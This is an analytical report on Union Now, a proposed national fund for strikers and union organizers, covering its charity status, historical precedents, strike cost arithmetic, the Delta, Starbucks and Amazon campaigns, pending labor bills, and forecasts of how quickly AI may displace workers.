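Nolan has long wanted to reach that money. The Capital Research Center, a conservative group that studies nonprofits, quotes him complaining that even foundations interested in labor prefer to fund organizations that write white papers. He sees outside money as "seed capital", since an established union can support itself on its members' dues. But if an employer can delay a new union's first contract for years, the dues don't arrive and the union keeps needing donations.

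In return for the tax benefit, a charity has less freedom than a union over whom it pays. A union can send every striker the same check regardless of need, while a 501(c)(3) has to serve a charitable purpose. The tax regulations make no special provision for strike pay, but they count relief of "the poor and distressed" and defense of "human and civil rights secured by law" as charitable. A striking warehouse worker with no savings easily fits the first description, and a worker whose employer illegally fired them for organizing may fit the second. Flat payments to well-paid software engineers on strike would be harder to justify.

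Union Now should therefore choose recipients from a broad group of workers, ask for some evidence of need, and record who received what and why. This paperwork would slow the grants down and might put some people off, since workers who fear being fired may not want to tell a stranger in writing that they are organizing.

A 501(c)(3) also may not support or oppose candidates for office, so Union Now cannot help Sanders or Mamdani win an election, though Sanders can ask his supporters to give to it. Union Now can do only limited lobbying, so others would have to do most of the work of passing the PRO Act.

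A charity can attract foundations and people who want a tax deduction, which is a better reason to set one up than getting around the Taft-Hartley Act. Our Revolution Media calls the charity structure a "workaround" for the act, which it says made solidarity between unions legally complicated. The act did complicate solidarity, but its limits on strikes and boycotts do not stop American unions from giving money to one another's strikes.

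### Whether it is the first national strike fund

Nelson told Wimbish that the labor movement "hasn't had a national strike fund". Wimbish begins her article with much the same claim, but later describes an earlier fund. She writes that unions paid for the car and steel campaigns of the 1930s and 1940s through a "centralized organizing and strike fund" at the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), the federation that set out to organize whole industries. Most of the money came from the United Mine Workers and the Amalgamated Clothing Workers. Our Revolution Media says instead that the CIO reshaped American labor but built no shared financial structure, and that each of its unions kept a separate strike fund.

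The two accounts may describe different stages. Established unions could pool money to organize an industry that had no strong union, and the new unions could then build separate strike funds from their own dues. Even so, Wimbish's account refutes the broadest version of the claim, because American unions had already used central money for organizing and strikes on a national scale.

Unlike Union Now's money, the CIO's came from union treasuries, and so ultimately from members' dues. The CIO spent much of it on staff, hiring hundreds of organizers, many of them young Communists and Socialists, whereas Union Now proposes to pay the workers themselves. Wimbish suspects that Union Now would also need full-time organizers if it grew, and suggests that young people from the Sanders and Mamdani campaigns could spend a year or two on the work. Nelson's stated plans don't include paying such organizers.

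Other groups already raise money from the public to support workers. We Are Somebody, founded by former Ohio state senator Nina Turner, uses donations to supplement the money that unions pay their strikers, according to Resistance Directory's *We Are Somebody*. Its donations pass through the arm of ActBlue that serves 501(c)(4) groups, which can do more political work than charities but generally cannot offer donors a tax deduction. The Labor Force also raises money online to back workers who organize at companies such as Starbucks, Amazon and Trader Joe's.

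Direct payments to workers without a union have a precedent too. Fortune (2022) described donor-funded stipends for technology workers striking or organizing at companies such as Netflix. In December 2021, employees of the video-game maker Activision Blizzard set up a fund for colleagues picketing over the company's response to sexual harassment claims. The technology industry had few unions, so these workers could not turn to an ordinary strike fund.

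Union Now's combination of features would be new. It would ask people nationwide for money, pay workers in any industry, help them before as well as after they have a union, and have the backing of several prominent labor leaders. Whether that makes it more than a larger version of We Are Somebody depends on how much it raises.

### What a strike would cost

If 30,000 workers at one company went on strike and each received $500 a week, the total would be $15 million a week, or $90 million after six weeks. If the money came from gifts of $25, Union Now would need 600,000 of them every week.

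Union Now's other kinds of grant cost far less. It has not announced the size of its payments, so the table uses round numbers to compare the grants.

| Use of the money | Workers | Weekly payment each | Length | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing income from a second job | 20 | $300 | 26 weeks | $156,000 |
| Supporting fired organizers | 50 | $500 | 52 weeks | $1.3 million |
| Strike the size of Harvard's | 4,000 | $500 | 6 weeks | $12 million |
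| Strike at a very large employer | 30,000 | $500 | 6 weeks | $90 million |

The largest strike in the table would cost Union Now about 69 times as much as supporting 50 fired organizers for a year. A modest fund could thus make a real difference to people building a union, even if it could not cover a week of a national strike. Amazon, Delta and Starbucks are awkward early priorities, because a new fund is least able to afford strikes at the biggest employers.

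Union Now would not have to cover all of the strike pay. If a union already paid its strikers $400 a week, raising that to $500 for 30,000 people would cost Union Now $3 million a week. Unions can also call out only some of their members. The United Auto Workers did this in 2023, when it struck selected plants at the three big Detroit carmakers and added more as talks went on. If 3,000 of the 30,000 workers were on strike at a time, paying each of them $500 would cost $1.5 million a week, although an employer might respond by locking out or laying off some of the others.

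Union Now has given no public fundraising total in the coverage of its launch or in Nelson's June essay, so these costs cannot be compared with what it has raised. EWOC's appeal gives some idea of how far ordinary labor fundraising falls short of them. If EWOC met its $20,000 goal and spent all of it on strike pay, it could support 40 people for one week. With Sanders's help, Union Now could surely raise much more than that, but it would need 750 times EWOC's goal to pay for one week of the large strike.

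Our Revolution Media argues that a national fund could affect negotiations even before it ran down. An employer can estimate how long a local union's savings will last and wait for them to run out. If the strikers could draw on a national fund, the employer would no longer know when their money would run out, and might settle sooner. The argument is plausible, but the fund would have this effect only if the employer believed it was large.

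The article's historical examples also show that whether money can help a strike depends on why the strike is failing. The United Mine Workers called off the Colorado coal strike in December 1914 because the union had run out of money, nearly eight months after the Ludlow Massacre, an attack on the strikers' camp. More money might have kept that strike going. In the Pullman railway strike of 1894, 250,000 workers in 27 states walked out, but the federal government sent troops, obtained court orders against the strike and had its leaders arrested. Strike pay would not have freed those leaders, though Our Revolution Media counts a lack of money among the causes of that defeat too.

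### What the public knows so far

Nelson's four-to-six-week review should have ended around the end of May. In her essay of 30 June, she describes the group's purpose but not how much it had raised, whether it had made any grants, how it would choose recipients or whether the workers' council exists. Union Now may have been paying workers by then without publicizing it, since naming organizers who receive grants could expose them to retaliation. However, it could publish totals and explain how it makes decisions without naming them.

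The lack of detail troubled sympathizers from the start. People's World reported that the website did not list the group's architects or initial funders, and that no speaker at the rally said where the start-up money came from. Online commenters also asked where the money came from and how the group would choose which workers to support. Our Revolution Media calls the missing names "a transparency gap worth watching". It argues that Union Now will become either a lasting institution or a political signal "with a fundraising page attached", depending on its rules for who gets money and how openly it applies them.

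An editor at the website Naked Capitalism was blunter. Introducing the site's reprint of Wilkins (2026), a news report on the rally, the editor complained of finding no details of the group's plans and asked whether the politicians would use their fundraising lists to send money to workers or whether the rally was a "one-off feel-good event". Wimbish's interview with Nelson, published a week after the rally, explains what the grants are for but does not settle whether the politicians will use their lists.

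Some supporters disagree about who should be involved. People's World quotes two online comments on the launch. Michael Byrne, a retired editor of the AFL-CIO's newspaper, thought the federation should join. Leonard Polletta warned against letting "the anti-Communists in the AFL-CIO" take hold of the group, because organized labor had collaborated with the CIA against popular movements overseas. The federation could bring money and access to most of the country's large unions, but also those unions' disputes over which campaigns deserve the money.

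The harshest criticism comes from LRI Online, the publication of a consultancy that advises employers on labor relations. It predicts that workers "might not ever see any of that money" because union officials will take it for themselves. It offers no evidence of wrongdoing at Union Now, which had barely begun to raise funds when the article appeared. The consultancy also stands to gain business when employers worry about unions, and the same article urges employers in retail, food service and aviation to assess how vulnerable they are to unions before Union Now becomes established. That advice is inconsistent with its prediction, because employers would have little reason to hurry if the money were going to disappear.

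The closest thing to a reply is Nelson's stated plan to keep the group's overhead low and get money directly into workers' hands. Brisack also describes grants paid straight to workers. A direct grant gives officials fewer chances to divert money than a payment passed through several organizations. But until Union Now publishes accounts, donors have to trust that it is following these plans, and low overhead could leave too few staff to check applications.

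The annual tax return that most sizable charities must file would settle some of this. If Union Now's financial year matches the calendar year, its first return is due in May 2027, or November with an extension. It should show how much the group raised, how much it spent on grants and what it paid its leaders, though a public charity can keep its donors' names out of the published version. Employers will also be able to read the return and estimate how long a strike the fund could support.

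## Is money what holds organizing back? Delta, Starbucks and Amazon

Union Now can speed up organizing only if workers who want a union lack the money to win one. Contributors to the labor law blog OnLabor believe many do. They describe worker organizations without adequate or stable funding, even as public support for unions has risen sharply. Nelson named the campaigns at Delta, Starbucks and Amazon as likely early recipients of grants, and all three have stalled at different points. Organizers at Delta are still collecting authorization cards, Starbucks baristas have won hundreds of union elections but have no contract, and Amazon is contesting an election it lost in 2022.

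### How many workers want a union

The 70 percent approval rate that Nelson cites matches Gallup's polls of all adults, including retired people, managers and the self-employed. More usefully, researchers in 2017 asked workers without a union how they would vote if their own workplace held a union election. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Building Worker Power*, 48 percent said they would vote for a union. That share was 50 percent higher than in a similar survey 22 years earlier, which implies an earlier share of about 32 percent.

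This survey roughly matches the estimate that 60 million workers would join a union if they could. According to official figures, the country had about 147 million wage and salary workers in 2025, of whom 16.5 million had a union contract. If 48 percent of the other 130 million would vote for a union, that is about 63 million people.

The estimate probably overstates how many people unions could sign up. It includes supervisors and others who have no legal right to organize. Respondents also answered without first sitting through an employer's anti-union campaign, and a hypothetical vote has no consequences. In a 2022 Gallup poll, most nonunion workers said they were not interested at all in joining a union. Gallup's question was about joining, which suggests dues and meetings more than voting does.

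Even half of 60 million would be twice the number of current members, so lack of interest cannot be the whole reason union density is so low. But a union needs a majority in each workplace, and 48 percent is just short of one, so the union would lose the vote wherever support is average or lower.

In California, unions won 80 percent of the 166 elections held on their own petitions in 2025, McBride and colleagues find. Organizers rarely ask for a vote they expect to lose, so this does not mean that four in five workplaces want a union. The wins also added only 6,322 members, in a state with 18 million workers outside farming. Most people who would vote for a union never get the chance, because nobody has organized their workplace. Grants that give workers time to organize could help, since somebody has to hold the first conversations and collect signed union cards.

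### Delta

Delta has about 29,000 flight attendants, and Nelson's union needs valid cards from about 14,500 of them to get a vote. A card expires a year after someone signs it, so organizers have to keep replacing old ones. If they spread the work evenly, they would have to collect about 280 a week to stay at the threshold.

The current drive began in 2019, after the union had lost three elections at Delta, the last narrowly in 2010. In September 2026 the campaign was still inviting flight attendants, on its Delta AFA website, to request authorization cards by mail or print them at home. Outsiders can't tell how close the drive is to having enough cards, because unions seldom reveal their count. A low number would discourage supporters, and a high one would alert the employer.

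Grants could pay flight attendants for time spent organizing. They fly with different crews and may not see the same coworker again for months, so organizers have to spend many hours in airport crew lounges. Airlines pay flight attendants mostly for time in the air, so those who drop a trip to organize lose income. If 100 flight attendants each gave up $1,000 a month in pay, replacing that income would cost $1.2 million a year.

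A grant could also support someone Delta fired illegally. The NLRB doesn't cover airlines, and a worker who says an airline fired them for organizing generally has to go to court. Few flight attendants could afford a long lawsuit without an income.

This money may not have to come from a charity. Guenthner (2026), in *Feds should not control what flight attendants can hear from Delta*, estimates that the union would collect $17 million a year in dues if it won, or nearly $600 from each flight attendant. At that rate, dues would repay the $1.2 million in less than a month. The union could lose all the money if it lost the vote, but it has a stronger reason to pay for this campaign than any outside donor. It also has a large parent union, the Communications Workers of America.

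Delta has long said that it prefers to deal with its employees directly. David Guenthner, who runs the advocacy group Workers for Opportunity and does not speak for Delta, says the airline's flight attendants have higher base pay and profit sharing than their unionized counterparts at American and United, and have had raises five years in a row. He argues that a union would start bargaining from scratch, with no guarantee of doing better.

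Guenthner was responding to a letter of 9 September 2026 in which Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ed Markey urged Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, to keep the company neutral. Guenthner calls that censorship, but two senators cannot require Delta to stay neutral, and the company remains free to campaign within the law.

His point about pay is harder to answer. Delta may be raising wages partly to keep the union out, and without a contract it can stop raising them. But a flight attendant who believes this could still decide not to sign a union card, because she already gets the raises without paying dues. A grant could pay for more organizers to argue with her, but it would not remove her reason for staying out.

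A strike fund would not help Delta's flight attendants for a long time. Even after winning a union vote, they could not strike until federal mediators released the two sides from talks. Guenthner himself notes that flight attendants at rival airlines spent years on old pay rates during negotiations. They were still working for wages, so strike pay could not have shortened the wait.

### Starbucks

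The Starbucks campaign grew quickly without a national fund. In the summer of 2021 the organizing committee in Buffalo, New York, went from 50 workers to more than 100 within a week, Brisack writes. On 9 December the baristas won two of three elections. In the following weeks Brisack and the other organizers heard from workers at about 200 more stores.

Money became important when the firings began. Brisack had promised coworkers that Starbucks would not fire them, because there were too many organizers to single anyone out. In February 2022 the company fired seven workers at a store in Memphis, and then others around the country, including Cassie Fleischer, who had trained Brisack as a barista and doubted the promise.

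A federal judge ordered Starbucks to rehire the Memphis workers that August. Supporting all seven until then at $500 a week would have cost less than $100,000, a small sum for a campaign that had become national, and other baristas would have seen that they could survive losing their jobs. Starbucks appealed, and in 2024 the Supreme Court used the case to make such orders harder to get, so workers fired now may need help for much longer.

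By November 2026, more than 700 Starbucks stores with 12,000 baristas had voted for Starbucks Workers United, and none had a contract, according to *Starbucks and Amazon workers step up campaigns as holidays approach* (Gruenberg, 2026). The union is asking for starting pay of $17 an hour, annual raises of 4 percent, at least three workers on the floor at all times and protection against firing without just cause.

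The two sides blame each other. Progressive International's *Starbucks Workers Are Calling for a Nationwide Boycott* (2026) reports that the baristas held their longest strike in November 2025 and say the company then briefly seemed ready to bargain before returning to stonewalling. Starbucks said around the time of the strike that the union had walked away from the table and that the company already offered the best job in retail. The law does not require either side to give way, so it is hard to tell who is right.

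Strike pay of $500 a week for all 12,000 baristas would cost $6 million a week. It would let them strike longer, but probably would not hurt Starbucks much. The company runs roughly 10,000 stores in the United States, and if every union store closed, more than nine in ten would still be open, often a short walk away. To put more pressure on the company, the union would have to organize many more stores or persuade customers to stay away.

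The union is now trying to persuade customers. On 25 August 2026 it called a national boycott, which the AFL-CIO and the Chicago Teachers Union joined. In November it sent a coffee truck on a tour of New York, Atlanta, Chicago and Los Angeles, according to the New York City Central Labor Council's *‘Boycott Starbucks’ Coffee Truck Tour Launches in New York City* (2026). The union needs much less money for a boycott than for a strike because nobody has to give up wages, although baristas could lose hours if sales fell.

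Starbucks has also done well in court. Three rulings in 2026 came from the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi:

- On 17 April the court threw out a finding that Starbucks broke the law by subpoenaing two pro-union workers at a store in La Quinta, California. The NLRB must decide the matter again under a different standard, HCAMag's *Starbucks wins as court vacates NLRB unfair labor practice ruling* reports.
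- On 14 May it threw out a finding that the company had illegally fired a shift supervisor who helped organize a store near Albany, New York. Judge James Graves wrote that the board might not have weighed the contradictory evidence properly, according to Bloomberg Law's *Starbucks Wins Fifth Circuit Challenge to NLRB Firing Ruling* (2026).
- On 23 June it upheld part of an order over threats, questioning and a firing at a store in Sylmar, California. Judge Jerry Smith (2026) called the board's findings "a mix of supported and unsupported conclusions".

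None of these rulings decides whether Starbucks has bargained in good faith, and the company has not been cleared in the April and May cases. But the board has to revisit events from 2022. Supporting the Albany supervisor at $500 a week for four years would have cost $104,000, more than helping all seven Memphis workers through their first months. A charity with many applicants could hardly promise that much to everyone.

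The stores in these cases are in New York and California, outside the Fifth Circuit. But a company may challenge an NLRB order in any circuit where it does business, and Starbucks began filing in the Fifth Circuit after the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, which required judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. In Bloomberg Law's *Employers Fight NLRB Rulings With Fifth Circuit Forum Shopping*, a former NLRB attorney said the company's lawyers were doing their job by looking for courts where it would win. Donations could pay for lawyers on the workers' side, but Starbucks could still choose where to file.

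### Amazon's Staten Island warehouse

Amazon's workers had even less money behind them. In the spring of 2022, employees at JFK8, a warehouse on Staten Island in New York City, voted 2,654 to 2,131 for the independent Amazon Labor Union. The organizers had raised about $120,000 online to pay for the campaign. Amazon had won a vote at its warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama, the year before, and it defeated another drive on Staten Island soon afterward.

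The union asked for talks the day after the count. More than four and a half years later, they have not started.

| Date | What happened at JFK8 |
|---|---|
| 1 April 2022 | The count shows a majority for the union |
| 11 January 2023 | An NLRB regional director certifies the result |
| 29 August 2024 | The board declines to review the certification |
| 30 September 2024 | The Fifth Circuit pauses the case over Amazon's claim that the board is unconstitutional |
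| 28 August 2025 | The court lifts the pause, but the board has too few members to rule |
| 1 April 2026 | The board orders Amazon to bargain |
| 16 October 2026 | Amazon and the union file briefs in the Fifth Circuit |

Allen Smith (2026) reports in *NLRB Orders Amazon to Bargain Despite Company’s Objections* that Amazon calls the certification "wrong on the facts and the law". In its October brief, the company accuses the union of "threats, coercion and intimidation" and says the union won only narrowly. The union describes the same result as a margin of almost 11 percent of the ballots. Both descriptions are defensible, since fewer than a third of the roughly 8,300 eligible voters voted yes.

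In the brief, Amazon's lawyers also defend its refusal to bargain, explaining that an employer cannot appeal directly against a union's certification. The employer has to refuse to bargain, wait for the board to find that illegal, and then challenge the finding in court. Kingston (2026), in *NLRB ordered Amazon to bargain with Staten Island workers*, calls this a test of the certification. Amazon is right about the procedure, so the board's order against it in April also let it bring the court challenge it wanted.

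The order requires Amazon to bargain when the union asks and to post a notice for 60 days, but little else. The board's decision, *Amazon.com Services LLC and Amazon Labor Union* (Murphy, Prouty and Mayer, 2026), awarded the workers nothing for the years without talks. David Prouty, the Democrat, would have made Amazon pay for any loss that the workers could prove and reasonably measure. The two Republican members, James Murphy and Scott Mayer, took no position on whether the certification was correct.

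The majority was following a 1970 precedent. The board had refused to overturn it in a hospital case on 26 February 2026, as The Left Hook's *The Amazon Bargaining Order Is a Rare Bright Spot* describes. If a first contract would raise pay by $1 an hour for 5,000 full-time workers, an employer would save about $10 million for each year it delayed signing, and would not have to repay any of it after losing in court. Employers argue that they should not have to pay for appealing lawfully, and some win. But the savings from delay also give employers that expect to lose a reason to appeal.

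Grants could still be useful at JFK8. Warehouses lose workers quickly, and many of the people who voted in 2022 must have left by now. Organizers have to win over their replacements, or the union could have few active members if bargaining finally begins. Union Now could pay for the time this takes and support anyone Amazon fired.

A longer strike would probably accomplish less, because Amazon can fill orders from other warehouses. The union also has a source of strike pay, because in 2024 it joined the Teamsters, who have well over a million members and a large strike fund. The Teamsters' legal efforts also led to a 2026 settlement under which Amazon stopped deducting time from strikers' leave balances, according to The Stand's *Amazon Teamsters win first bargaining order against company* (2026).

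Grants can't make the Fifth Circuit rule sooner or make the board more favorable to unions. An NLRB judge has also ordered Amazon to bargain at a delivery center in San Francisco. Bhutani reports in *NLRB Orders Amazon to Bargain With Teamsters at San Francisco Facility* that Amazon is appealing. The appeal may give the board's Republican majority a chance to narrow the rule on when the board can order bargaining, according to Law360's *NLRB Judge Hits Amazon With Bargaining Order At SF Facility*.

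### First contracts, firings and consultants

Most employers are smaller than these three, but delay is common among them too. The average time from a union's election victory to a first contract is 465 days, according to a Bloomberg Law analysis cited in NPR's *House approves labor-friendly bill with support from 20 Republicans* (2026). The typical wait is probably longer, because the average can include only workers who eventually got a contract. It leaves out the Buffalo baristas, for instance, who have yet to sign one.

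McBride and colleagues avoid this problem by following every unit formed in California in 2024. Half of those units still had no contract by the spring of 2026. Some were little more than a year old, and some unions may have made demands that a reasonable employer would refuse. But California is one of the friendliest states for unions, so workers elsewhere may do worse.

The evidence on illegal firings is weaker. The 2019 report that found charges in 41.5 percent of election campaigns also found that in about one campaign in five, a union or worker accused the employer of illegally firing someone. The true rate could be higher or lower. The report matched charges filed with the NLRB to elections without establishing how many were true, and it missed workers who never filed a charge, as well as drives that collapsed before a vote because the employer had fired the organizers.

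LaborLab, a group that monitors anti-union consultants, and the Economic Policy Institute, both of which favor unions, estimate that employers spent $1.7 billion opposing unions in 2025. Munis (2026), in *Labor union participation is on the rise*, explains that the total covers consultants and lawyers, including lawyers who represent companies in legal cases. Companies would need some of that legal work even if they accepted their unions. The researchers' narrower estimate of $442 million a year, for campaign services alone, is a better measure of what employers spend to defeat organizing.

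Both numbers are partly estimates. Federal law requires employers to report what they pay consultants to persuade workers, but exempts loosely defined "advice". In 2024 only 153 employers filed a report, though workers and unions filed more than 3,200 election petitions. LaborLab believes that over 70 percent of employers facing a union drive hire a consultant. If so, only about one in fifteen of the employers that hired one reported it, and the researchers had to estimate the rest.

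Amazon reported about $26 million for 2025. Its spokesman, Sam Stephenson, told Fortune that outside groups often lie to its workers or intimidate them, and that the company brings in experts to provide "objective facts". He added that Amazon spends more than $1 billion a year to raise pay and lower health costs for its American warehouse and delivery workers.

Teke Wiggin, who co-wrote the study, says that many employers could pay for a decent first contract with the money they spend on consultants and lawyers. That may be true of a small company, but not of Amazon, which has roughly a million American employees. Its $26 million would give each of them $26 a year. A general raise would cost Amazon far more than fighting a union does.

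Union Now could never match what employers spend, but it may not need to. The Staten Island workers beat Amazon with $120,000 because they talked to their coworkers every day, which the consultants did not do. Money helps workers most before a vote, when a few hundred hours of someone's time can determine whether one is held.

### Whether the law matters more than money

Many labor lawyers and organizers would say that Union Now is addressing the smaller problem, a lack of money. The Starbucks and Amazon workers followed the legal process for unionizing, and their employers could still avoid a contract for years at little cost. More money for organizing would produce more unions in the same position.

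Amazon's experience in Canada supports this view. In July 2025 an arbitrator in British Columbia ruled that the company had broken provincial law so flagrantly at a warehouse in Delta, a suburb of Vancouver, that a fair election was impossible, so the union, Unifor, won recognition automatically. When Unifor and Amazon could not agree on terms, another arbitrator imposed a contract on 16 November 2026, Gruenberg reports. It was the first collective agreement at Amazon in North America, according to Common Dreams' *'Historic Breakthrough' for Amazon Warehouse Workers Celebrated on Black Friday* (2026). Unifor faced the same company as the workers on Staten Island, but got a contract because the law did not let Amazon refuse one indefinitely.

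Still, the contract came about 16 months after recognition, roughly the American average. Amazon can also leave, as it did in Quebec, where it closed all seven of its warehouses in January 2025 after workers at one of them had unionized. The company said the closures were about costs and had nothing to do with the union.

Supporters of Union Now can reply that organizing usually comes before legal rights. American workers built unions for generations before Congress protected them in 1935, and for nearly two years afterward many large companies ignored the new law because they expected the Supreme Court to strike it down. In February 1937, two months before the court upheld the law, General Motors gave in to the United Auto Workers after workers occupied its plants in Flint, Michigan, for 44 days. Established unions funded the organizing drives in the car and steel industries in the same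 period, so this history also supports Nelson's case for a fund.

But the Flint workers won because they stopped a large part of the company's production. Few Starbucks stores or Amazon warehouses are as hard to replace as the Flint plants were, and since 1939 employers have been free to fire workers who occupy a plant. Strikers today would need to strike somewhere similarly critical, such as an air cargo hub, where a fund could help them hold out. If they are scattered among hundreds of stores, more money mainly prolongs the dispute.

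Money and law hold workers back at different stages. Lack of money is a serious obstacle before a vote and after a firing, particularly for workers with no large union behind them. In all three of Nelson's examples, the workers have a large union's support: the Communications Workers at Delta, the service employees' union SEIU at Starbucks and the Teamsters at Amazon. Union Now's grants might accomplish more at smaller employers where nobody has started a campaign, though victories there would attract less attention and fewer donors.

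### Bills in Congress after the November 2026 elections

The Faster Labor Contracts Act has advanced further than any other proposal. It would require employers to start bargaining and let federal mediators step in if there was no contract after 90 days. If mediation failed, an arbitrator would settle the terms soon afterward. The House passed it in June 2026 by 230 votes to 193, with 20 Republicans in favor. CBS News' *House passes pro-union bill after 20 Republicans defy party* (2026) describes how supporters went around the Republican leadership with a discharge petition, which forces a vote once 218 members sign it.

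Business groups object that an arbitrator who doesn't have to run the company could impose wages it can't afford. Workers would also lose the chance to vote on their first contract. The bill's supporters answer that the threat of arbitration would lead most employers to settle first.

The bill would most help workers like the Starbucks baristas, whose employer recognizes the union but has not signed a contract. It might not have helped at JFK8, because Amazon denies it has a duty to bargain and could presumably still take that argument to court. Delta's flight attendants would gain nothing from it, because the Railway Labor Act covers airlines.

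The bill had not become law by early December 2026. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to start over in the next Congress. According to OnLabor, Democratic victories in the November elections created openings for labor legislation in Congress and the states. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump can veto legislation passed by Congress until his term ends in January 2029.

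The PRO Act, which Sanders's plan to double union membership relies on, will be harder to pass. It too would provide for arbitration of first contracts, but it would also bar employers from permanently replacing strikers and fine those that break the law. The House passed versions in 2020 and 2021, and both died in the Senate. The narrower bill has won over some Republicans partly because it leaves out the fines and the ban on replacing strikers.

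States have tried to act without Congress. In September 2025 California authorized its own labor agency to take up private-sector disputes when the NLRB could not or would not handle them. McBride and colleagues report that a federal judge blocked the law before the end of the year. In November 2026 the Ninth Circuit appeals court blocked another California law protecting workers who refuse to attend their employer's anti-union meetings. So even states where Democrats gained power in November have limited room to help most private-sector workers unless Congress or the Supreme Court gives them more.

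## How fast AI is replacing workers and how fast unions can grow

Unless Congress acts, American workers will keep organizing under the rules that have let Starbucks and Amazon go years without a union contract. Whether they can organize before AI crushes them, the question in Fuller's headline, depends on how quickly AI displaces workers and how quickly unions can add members. Union growth is fairly easy to estimate, but the effect of AI is much harder because a company that adopts it can lay people off, stop hiring, or keep everyone and change their work.

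### What Sanders and his staff predict

Mamdani put no date on his warning about AI and robots, but Sanders often gives dates for his. Four days after the rally, he told a press conference in Washington that without a "counter reaction", millions of truck, bus and taxi drivers would very likely lose their jobs within a decade. He credited this prediction to unnamed experts, Axios reports. He also said that "in 10 years, the idea of a manufacturing job will no longer exist", according to TechRadar. Common Dreams quotes him making a similar claim about warehouses.

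He gives some of his reasons in the opinion piece that Senator Bernie Sanders's office published. He had ridden in a driverless Waymo car in San Francisco, and the company already operates in ten major cities. Driverless trucks are using highways in Texas. He also cites Bezos's factory plan and Musk's aim of building a million robots a year at Tesla. The cars and trucks are good evidence that driving jobs are at risk, but they don't show how soon most of those jobs will disappear.

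Bezos's and Musk's plans support the claim about factories much more weakly. American manufacturers employ more than 12 million people, so they would have to cut over 100,000 jobs a month to have none left in ten years. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that manufacturers added 13,000 jobs in November 2026, helped by heavy investment in AI.

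Sanders's staff on the Senate labor committee made a more detailed prediction in October 2025. Senate HELP Committee Minority Staff's *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025) estimates that AI and automation could replace 97 million American jobs within ten years. The staff took 15,638 tasks in 774 occupations from a federal database of the tasks people do at work. They asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to judge whether technology could do each task fully, partially, only with a human involved, or not at all within ten years. They combined the ratings into a score for each occupation, counting core tasks double. Then they converted the score into a percentage of workers displaced and multiplied it by the number of people in the occupation in 2023.

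Converting tasks to workers is the weakest step. The staff expect 64 percent of accounting jobs to disappear. Suppose AI can do that share of accountants' work. A firm with 100 accountants could dismiss 64 of them, keep all 100 and take on more clients, or do something in between. Its choice depends on how much more accounting people would buy at a lower price, which the model has no information about. The ratings are also a language model's guesses about the future, and a newer model might give quite different ones.

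The staff acknowledged that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and called their result one potential future. They expected some jobs to survive in every occupation they highlighted. In their model, 61 percent of team assemblers and 47 percent of heavy truck drivers lose their jobs, so Sanders's claim about the end of manufacturing jobs goes well beyond his staff's estimate.

Free-market critics objected quickly. The economics writer Pethokoukis (2025), in *Bernie Sanders' misguided AI jobs panic*, argued that the staff had confused automation with annihilation. Rinehart (2025), in *Senator Sanders’ AI Report Ignores the Data on AI and Inequality*, pointed out that the model leaves out what it costs a company to adopt AI and how workers' tasks change when it does. He noted that a small difference in method had once lowered the estimated share of jobs at risk from automation from 47 percent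 to 9 percent.

Rinehart also argued that 100 million lost jobs would be no more than about a fifth of normal turnover, since 4 to 6 million American jobs end every month. But most of that turnover consists of people who quit or whose employers replace them, so the position usually remains for someone else to fill, which it wouldn't if a machine took it over.

Sanders relies heavily on predictions by the AI executives he criticizes. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. Shapero reports in *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers* that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggested in February 2026 that AI could take over white-collar work within 18 months. Sam Altman of OpenAI expects a milder disruption. These executives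 see new systems before the public does, but they benefit when customers and investors believe that AI can replace employees. Suleyman's 18 months end in August 2027, and Amodei's five years end in May 2030.

### What AI could do and how many employers use it

Many alarming figures about AI and jobs measure how much work AI could do. The Senate staff cite OpenAI researchers' finding that language models could eventually affect more than half the tasks in 46 percent of jobs, and a McKinsey estimate that AI and related technologies could automate the activities that fill 60 to 70 percent of employees' time. Such figures help identify the occupations most open to change, but they can't show that anyone has lost a job, because employers first have to buy the technology, make it work and decide that they need fewer people.

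Many employers have not yet started using AI. A quarter of American workplaces use it, and 28 percent expect to be using it within six months, according to Census Bureau figures cited in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In computing and publishing, more than 60 percent use it. Adoption is slightly higher than companies predicted six months earlier. These figures count a business as a user whether it has automated a department or just drafts emails with a chatbot.

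*Workforce in motion*, from the consulting firm McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), gives a central estimate of 11 million workers who will have to change occupation over the next decade, with a range of 6 to 16 million. The consultants think the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces, mainly in health care, construction and management. But they expect only about one in seven of these workers to be able to switch with little or no retraining.

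### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Economists at Goldman Sachs count the layoffs that companies attribute to AI. Lichtenberg reports a total of 208,000 from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. American employers lay off about 1.6 million people a month for all reasons, so they attribute roughly three in every thousand layoffs to AI.

That count could be too high or too low. A company with weak sales may blame AI for layoffs because investors like to hear that it is modernizing. Another may not mention AI, to avoid alarming its staff. The count also misses teams that shrink because nobody replaces the people who leave. Faisal (2026) adds in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* that the bank has not shown how it compiles the figure.

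Companies also cut jobs to pay for AI. Andy Challenger, whose firm tracks announced layoffs, said in April that the money for some jobs was going to AI whether or not AI was doing the work. A worker laid off to free up money for data centers has lost her job because of AI spending, but AI has not taken over her work.

Challenger's count of job cuts attributed to AI is erratic. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026, about 40 percent of that month's total, and for only 1,265 in October. Over the year to October, they cited market and economic conditions more often than AI. The October figure doesn't fit a steady rise in AI layoffs, although a few big companies can dominate any single month.

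Using a statistical model, Goldman also estimated in June 2026 that AI was causing a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects. That is 132,000 a year, or less than a tenth of one percent of all American jobs. The bank estimates that construction employment linked to data centers has grown by 319,000 jobs more than the industry's usual trend since 2022. Those jobs will end when the buildings are finished, and few of them will go to the customer service agents and designers who have lost work.

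### Jobs never offered

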